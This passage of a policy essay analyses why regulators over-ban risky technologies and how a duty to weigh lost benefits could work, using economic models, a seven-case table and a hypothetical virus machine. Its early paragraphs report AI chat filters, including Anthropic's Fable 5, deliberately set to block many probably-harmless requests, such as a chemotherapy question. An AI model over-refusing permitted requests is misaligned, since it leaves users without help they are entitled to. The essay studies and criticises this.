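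People would still choose the number. Anthropic's classifiers became stricter in June 2026 because the people who trained them were responding to a government order. Even before that, staff had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests they knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The larger margin may have been wise, but designers who feared only failing to block a dangerous request could widen it in the same way, and the software would apply their caution to every case.

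The bias could also enter through the examples the system learns from. Suppose 1,000 past proposals resemble a new one and 5 of them were dangerous. The right estimate of the danger is 0.5 percent, so the system should permit the new proposal. But if the people labelling the examples are afraid of missing a danger and also mark 20 safe but doubtful proposals as dangerous, the system learns a rate of 2.5 percent and imposes a ban. An auditor who checked only the written weights would miss this bias, because the weights themselves would be fair.

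Retraining might make this worse. When a permitted technology causes harm, the designers can add it to the examples of danger. They get no comparable evidence when the system bans a safe technology, so most new examples would be of harmful technologies it wrongly permitted. Each round of training could make the system stricter, even if its designers wanted it to be impartial.

A company can keep a copy of what its chatbot's filter blocked and check it for mistakes. Anthropic stores the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false alarms. A reviewer can see within seconds that a question about chemotherapy was harmless, and the company can then correct the filter for all its users at once. The enforcer's false alarms would be much harder to recognise. A reviewer reading the rejected application for the benchtop virus machine would face the same scientific dispute as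 the system that rejected it, and if she feared blame for a pandemic, she would probably label the machine dangerous too.

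## What the cases share and what a duty to weigh benefits needs in order to work

The seven institutions differ most in who notices a wrongful restriction and what that person can do about it.

| Case | Who pays for a false alarm | Who can complain | Does the mistake come to light? | Duty to weigh lost benefits | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | The public and other agencies | Staff with clearances, and outsiders who know what to request | Rarely, and often decades later | None | Much unnecessary secrecy, though nobody knows how much |
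| Wartime patents | Inventors | Inventors, with no right of appeal | Partly, after the war | None | Most orders lasted until the war ended, and some later inventions never appeared |
| Drug approval | Patients and drug companies | Companies and organised patients | Often, through sales abroad | Informal, plus deadlines | Faster reviews, but one standard of proof for very different diseases |
| Nuclear licensing | Applicants, and lately the commissioners | Applicants, Congress and the president | Seldom, because companies give up before applying | Since 2024, though the agency reads it narrowly | Faster permits, for several possible reasons |
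| Chemicals | Manufacturers, and the EPA when it loses in court | Anyone who can prove an injury | Sometimes, during a lawsuit | Strict from 1976 to 2016, narrower since | No new bans for decades after one defeat |
| British finance | Banks and borrowers | Firms, ministers and Parliament | Rarely | Weak, since 2023 | More attention to growth, but continued caution |
| AI filters | Users, and the company through lost sales | Users, immediately | Often, from stored conversations | None | Quick changes in both directions |

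### Where the four premises hold

In most of these cases, regulators were punished for failing to prevent harm. The accident at Three Mile Island made the nuclear regulator stricter, and the 2008 financial crisis still seemed to influence British regulators 17 years later. The old Atomic Energy Commission is the clearest exception, because its chairman had more to lose by stopping a reactor than by approving it.

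False alarms went unpunished when the people they harmed could not see the loss or had no power to object, but they were punished when a company owned the restricted product and could go to court. One badly supported ban hurt the EPA so much that the agency left dangerous chemicals on sale.

Officials generally responded to such pressures, but voting rules, habit and haste also caused unnecessary restrictions. Mistakes lasted longest where nobody could compare restricting something with allowing its use. Drug regulators could make that comparison by looking at countries where a drug was sold, and users of a suspended AI model could make it because they had already tried the model.

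The enforcer's incentives would therefore depend on how early it acted. The maker of a finished virus machine would know what it had lost and could fight the ban. If the enforcer instead banned the research that might have led to the machine, the unmade product would have no owner, and the ban would resemble a state secret in that nobody would know what they had lost. None of the seven institutions has tried a duty to weigh benefits under those conditions, so the evidence on such duties comes from easier cases.

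### What a duty has to change

Suppose a law tells the enforcer to weigh lost benefits. Let *d* be what the enforcer suffers when someone catches it ignoring this duty, and *g* the chance of being caught. As before, *m* is its penalty for a miss and *f* its penalty for a false alarm. It will impose an unjustified ban only when

*pm* > (1 − *p*)*f* + *gd*

In the example of the thousand proposals, the enforcer's *m* was 9,999 and *f* was 1, while a fair enforcer banned only proposals with more than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. To stop the first enforcer from banning anything safer than that, *gd* must be at least 99. If reviewers catch one breach in 100, *d* must be at least 9,900, almost as much as the enforcer suffers for a catastrophe. If they catch every breach, a *d* of 99 is enough. For American officials who classify too much information, *g* is close to zero.

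The duty should penalize an enforcer for weighing badly, not for every ban on something safe, because even a fair enforcer raises many false alarms. Reviewers can judge whether a ban was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, even if nobody ever learns whether the machine was safe.

A legislature that can't make *gd* large enough has another option, which is to let someone with different incentives decide.

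### Why officials neglect what nobody measures

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why people told to pursue two goals often pursue only one. It starts with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics say teachers paid this way will drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

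Suppose an official at the enforcer spends *t*<sub>1</sub> hours looking for dangers and *t*<sub>2</sub> hours estimating lost benefits. Her employer rewards the two kinds of work at rates *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> per hour, and the work costs her *C*(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>) in effort. She will do some of each only if another hour of either brings the same reward, which must also equal the cost of the extra effort:

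*a*<sub>1</sub> = *a*<sub>2</sub> = *C*′(*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>)

If nobody can measure how well she estimates benefits, *a*<sub>2</sub> is zero. Any reward for finding dangers then leads her to spend all her time on them. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that an employer who needs both kinds of work may do best to pay a fixed wage, if people will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. They think this helps explain why home renovation contracts seldom reward builders for finishing on time. A builder who hurried would neglect the parts of the job that the owner can't easily check.

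For the enforcer, the equivalent of a fixed wage is a promise not to punish officials for honest misses. Its founders could protect officials' salaries, but they could not stop newspapers and voters from blaming those officials after a disaster. The model also suggests a more practical remedy, which is to give the most easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another when the work can be divided. Someone at the enforcer would then have estimating lost benefits as their whole job.

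The legal scholar Eric Biber applies this theory to government in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009). He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure, even if its officials share the legislature's aims. Weighing the lost benefits of a banned technology is such a goal.

Ambition can make the neglect worse. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) models officials who try to impress future employers. If one striking success is enough to prove their talent, they do better by concentrating on one task than by dividing their effort between two. In one version of the model, even a slight personal preference for one task is enough to stop them dividing their effort. An agency told to weigh safety against benefits may therefore pursue only safety or only benefits.

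### Review by courts and appeal panels

Courts can make an agency take an unwelcome duty seriously. The National Environmental Policy Act requires American agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects, including agencies whose main purpose is to build things. Biber considers the threat of lawsuits one of the most important reasons the Act had any effect. That threat gave agencies a reason to hire people who could write studies that would withstand a legal challenge.

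But the Act mostly led agencies to make small improvements to projects they had already chosen, and rarely changed the underlying plans. An enforcer could likewise comply by attaching a long study of lost benefits to a ban it had already decided on.

The asbestos ruling shows the opposite failure. The EPA had to analyse every milder restriction before it could act, while nobody had to justify leaving a chemical on sale. A court would treat the enforcer more fairly if it demanded the same comparison of harms and benefits for permitting a technology as for banning it. The court could also leave a faulty ban in force for a few months while the enforcer corrected the analysis, because no court could undo the spread of a dangerous design.

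The panel that hears appeals about American state secrets is a less burdensome alternative. A majority of the members present can overrule an agency, according to a copy of the panel's rules on CustomsMobile, whereas wartime patent officials needed unanimous agreement to lift an order. The panel's members come from the agencies, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that it has repeatedly overruled a member's own agency, so people can evidently judge a restriction more fairly when they did not impose it.

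Those reversals have done little to change how agencies behave, and an official whose decision the panel reverses normally faces no penalty. Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) praises the panel but finds that it has had no appreciable effect on some agencies' habits. In an early count, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*, the panel had released more information from 64 percent of 1,195 documents. By 2015 it had done so for about three-quarters of some 2,400, which implies a rate of roughly 85 percent for the later ones. Requesters may have become better at choosing cases, but the figures don't show that agencies became more careful.

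Appeals also favour people with time and expertise. A core group of researchers and historians files most of them, as LLRX's *Unlocking History* reports.

### Checking bans at random

Random checks do not depend on anyone's complaint. American tax officials audit some people because their returns look suspicious and others at random. Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, used both kinds of audit to study how fairly the tax authority chooses its targets. Only the random audits can show how many errors exist among people nobody suspected.

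Suppose the enforcer has banned 1,000 technologies and outside scientists re-examine 50 of them, chosen at random. If they find that 40 of those bans were unjustified, the share of unjustified bans among all 1,000 is probably between about 69 and 91 percent. Fifty reviews would be enough to detect severe overclassification, and the legislature could then reduce the enforcer's powers or replace its leaders.

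The scientists who review the bans would need to be less afraid of blame than the enforcer. If a reviewer's name appears on the decision to release a machine that later starts a pandemic, she has the same reason for caution as the official who banned it. Reviewers could report only an overall error rate and leave each ban in force until someone else reconsidered it. They could then answer honestly with less risk to themselves, but their report would not directly lift any particular ban.

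Reviewing the same files again also can't settle a scientific dispute. To settle one, researchers would have to test some of the banned technologies in secure laboratories, and the most dangerous might be too risky to test even there.

### A limited budget for bans

A limit on the number of bans can correct the enforcer's choices without changing its fears. In the example of the thousand proposals, the frightened enforcer wanted to ban them all. If the law allowed only ten bans, the enforcer would ban the ten riskiest proposals, as a fair enforcer would.

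When inventions differ in value, the limit should apply to the benefits lost rather than the number of bans. The social rule, *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, can also be written as

*p* / [(1 − *p*)*B*] > 1/*H*

so society should ban first whatever carries the most danger per unit of expected benefit lost. An enforcer with a fixed allowance of lost benefits would choose in nearly the same order, because that is how it would avoid the most blame for its allowance.

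The allowance is hard to set. If 40 proposals, rather than ten, had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, an allowance of ten bans would force the enforcer to permit 30 of them. Each of those 30 would leave society worse off by an expected 4 units, for a total of 120. The enforcer would also have an incentive to underestimate the benefits of whatever it wanted to ban, so someone else would have to estimate them.

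Tirole describes an arrangement that could make the limit less rigid. A government may leave a project to the ministry that wants it while costs are normal, but give control to a stricter finance ministry if costs rise too far. Similarly, the enforcer could decide alone within its allowance, but need the consent of a body responsible for health and prosperity to go beyond it. That body might block a necessary ban, so the enforcer would still need the power to impose a short emergency ban without consent.

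### Making bans expire

Expiry dates address the premise that false alarms are never corrected. Tirole's general argument for short commitments is that they let a later government correct a policy that an interest group won from an earlier one. The same argument applies to a ban that officials imposed out of fear.

An expiry date does little if officials can ignore it or renew the ban without effort. President Obama ordered a new centre to review and declassify 400 million pages of old secrets by the end of 2013, but only 22 percent of those pages reached the public, according to Unredacted's *The Menace of Overclassification* (2014). Invention secrecy orders now expire after a year, but agencies renew most of them. The one mass release in these cases came in 1945, when wartime orders ended unless an agency asked for an exception.

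Renewing a ban should therefore take more effort than lifting it, but not so much that an overworked enforcer lets a ban on something dangerous lapse. Officials would also need new evidence, but if nobody has touched the virus machine for five years, they may know no more about it than when they banned it.

### An advocate for lost benefits

An official who must search for evidence on both sides may have little reason to do so. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole 1999) develops this argument for assigning the two sides to different people, and Tirole's 1993 paper contains an early version.

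Suppose the enforcer will let only secure hospitals use the virus machine unless new evidence changes the decision. Proof of danger would lead to a ban, and proof of great medical value would lead to unrestricted sale. If an investigator finds both, they cancel out and the hospital rule stays. She has a 60 percent chance of finding each kind of proof if she looks for it, and she receives a bonus only if her work changes the decision.

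If she investigates only the danger, she has a 60 percent chance of a bonus. If she investigates both sides, she gets a bonus only when she finds exactly one kind of proof, and the chance of that is

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent

When the chance of finding proof is above one half, no set of bonuses based only on the final decision will make an investigator look into both sides, because she would do twice the work for a smaller chance of reward.

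Hiring two advocates solves this problem. Each has a 24 percent chance of winning, which requires that she find proof and her opponent does not. If a search costs $10,000, a prize of about $42,000 makes searching worthwhile for each advocate. The employer could instead pay one investigator for each piece of evidence, but it is hard to define in a contract what will count as evidence.

An advocate who finds evidence for the other side will hide it, and Tirole warns that this can leave the original policy in place too often. If that policy is a temporary ban, hiding evidence will tend to prolong it.

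It can help to hear the advocates in turn. In *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), an advocate may stop searching once her opponent has found something, unless the employer also pays her for keeping the original policy. If she starts after her opponent has reported, the employer can match her reward to the report she has to answer. European governments often prepare budgets this way, with ministries asking for money before the finance ministry looks for cuts. Hearing the advocates in turn is cheaper, but it either takes longer or produces less evidence.

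The theory assumes that whoever hears the evidence acts on it fairly, which Tirole himself calls a strong assumption. A frightened enforcer would not act fairly, because its threshold for a ban depends only on the penalties it faces for error. Better evidence of benefits would not change that threshold, so an advocate for those benefits needs either a fairer decision-maker or some power of her own.

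American dam licensing offers some evidence that advice alone can work. In 1986 Congress required the commission that licenses hydroelectric dams to take wildlife agencies' comments more seriously. According to Biber, the legal scholars DeShazo and Freeman found that the commission then attached more environmental conditions to its licences, and that the increase was correlated with the agencies' participation. They did not examine the effect of lawsuits, which might explain part of the change. Agencies are also reluctant to criticise each other, so an advocate inside government may soften its criticism over time.

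Presidents Reagan and George H.W. Bush gave the Office of Management and Budget something close to a veto over new regulations. The office checked whether each rule's benefits justified its costs. In August 1983, its officials could not name a single rule that an agency had issued after they disapproved it, and three years later they could name only six. Agencies hired their own analysts to prepare for these reviews. But the office depended on the president's support and interfered less under President Clinton, who cared less about it. It also usually did not apply strict review to rules that relaxed regulation, the same one-sidedness that made the asbestos ruling so harmful. An advocate who can veto bans therefore needs an equally strong opponent who can challenge permits.

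### Capture and repeal

A duty to weigh benefits gives companies a new way to influence the enforcer. They know more about their products than anyone else, and each has far more at stake than any single member of the public. A benefits advocate would rely on the companies for information and might come to see herself as representing them.

This influence would also be uneven. Suppose two technologies are equally dangerous and equally useful, and the enforcer's penalty for a miss is 4,950. A large company owns one and can impose a penalty of 50 on the enforcer for a wrongful ban. Nobody owns the other, so the penalty for wrongly banning it is only 1. The enforcer's threshold for a ban is 1 percent for the company's technology and 0.02 percent for the other. It would treat the company's product fairly while banning almost any similar research at a university.

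Tirole explains many rigid bureaucratic rules as protection against this kind of influence, because an official with no discretion has no favors to sell. A limit on computing power for AI training, for example, is hard to corrupt. But it applies regardless of what a particular model could do for medicine, so protecting the enforcer from capture this way makes it worse at weighing benefits. The advocate's job is easier to protect if the enforcer's founders fund the position many years ahead and forbid her to work for affected companies after she leaves.

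A reform could also work too well, and Biber warns that the secondary goal may then take over the agency. The Atomic Energy Commission granted a construction permit for the Fermi 1 reactor against its experts' advice, and an enforcer might make similar decisions if it began to measure itself by the inventions it released.

After a disaster, the public might also demand that the duty be dropped. This is a prediction, since none of the seven cases includes such a repeal, but regulators became stricter after Three Mile Island even though their basic legal task did not change. Some tightening would be justified. If an accident raised the estimated risk from a technology from 0.5 to 2 percent, a fair enforcer with a 1 percent threshold should ban it. Banning unrelated technologies as well would be an overreaction. A duty that only a large majority of governments could repeal might survive the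 first months of anger, but it would also be harder to correct if it were badly written.

### What changes for a global enforcer

Most of these remedies rely on conditions that a global enforcer would remove. When one country delays a drug, doctors elsewhere can show what its patients are missing. After a worldwide ban, no country could provide such evidence. The enforcer could replace a little of that evidence by letting a few secure sites use banned technologies, and by letting regions set their own rules for technologies whose worst accidents would stay local.

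The people with the most to gain may not have been born yet, so they can't organise as AIDS patients did. A public advocate could represent them, but they could not tell her what they wanted or dismiss her for doing a bad job.

She would also have to put a value on inventions that nobody has made. She could start with the record of a research field. If one project in 100 in some branch of medicine has led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives, the average project has saved 1,000 lives. That average is a poor guide to any single project, since 99 of the 100 saved nobody, and a new field has no record. But using the average is better than counting the benefits as zero just because no one can describe them.

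Finally, a mistaken release may be irreversible. Once the design of a virus is released, nobody can withdraw it the way a national regulator can withdraw a bad drug. The enforcer would therefore have to lift bans in steps, starting with uses it could still stop.

### A possible duty

A duty designed around these problems might have five parts:

1. The enforcer's safety staff publish as much of their case as they safely can. An independent advocate then has six months to estimate what each option would lose, including protection against other catastrophes. A temporary ban applies meanwhile.
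2. A separate panel chooses by majority between free use, licensed use and a ban. Its members serve one long term, and they must compare harms and benefits in the same way whichever option they choose.
3. Every ban ends after five years unless the panel votes to renew it. A ban that ends becomes a licence for use at secure sites, not permission for everyone.
4. Each year, outside scientists check a random sample of both bans and permits, and the panel publishes both error rates.
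5. If the estimated benefits lost to bans pass a fixed limit, any new ban lasting more than six months needs the consent of a body responsible for health and prosperity.

Suppose the virus machine would save 8,000 lives if anyone could buy it, but would also have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If only 20 secure hospitals could use it, it would save 3,000 lives and the chance of a pandemic would fall to 0.01 percent. The advocate also finds a 0.02 percent chance that, without the machine, an engineered bacterium would kill 10 million people. The 20 hospitals could use the machine to prevent those deaths.

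| Option | Expected deaths from the machine | Lives not saved by treatment | Expected deaths from the bacterium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Licence for 20 hospitals | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Ban | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The panel should choose the licence. An enforcer that feared only misses would look at the first column of deaths and choose the ban. If the pandemic could kill all 8 billion people but the bacterium could still kill only 10 million, the licence would carry 800,000 expected deaths, and the panel should also choose the ban. The duty to weigh lost benefits would change that result only if the machine also protected against extinction.

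### What the duty cannot fix

The panel's members might share the enforcer's fears. They would not run the safety office, but after a pandemic everyone would know how they had voted. A single long term would protect their jobs but not their reputations. Secret votes would protect them more, but would also hide a member who had taken a bribe.

Reviewers, advocates and judges would all need to see dangerous details, and any of them could leak what they saw. If the enforcer withheld the details, they could not test its claims. The transportation auditors had this problem when they lacked the clearances to check most of their sample. The duty would make the enforcer decide who saw the details, but any decision would still carry risk.

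The weight given to the lives of future generations would determine many of the panel's decisions about extinction, and no procedure could establish what that weight should be.

The duty would also not cover research that scientists never proposed because they expected a ban. Reviewers who sample the enforcer's decisions would find no record of a biologist who chose a safer subject instead.
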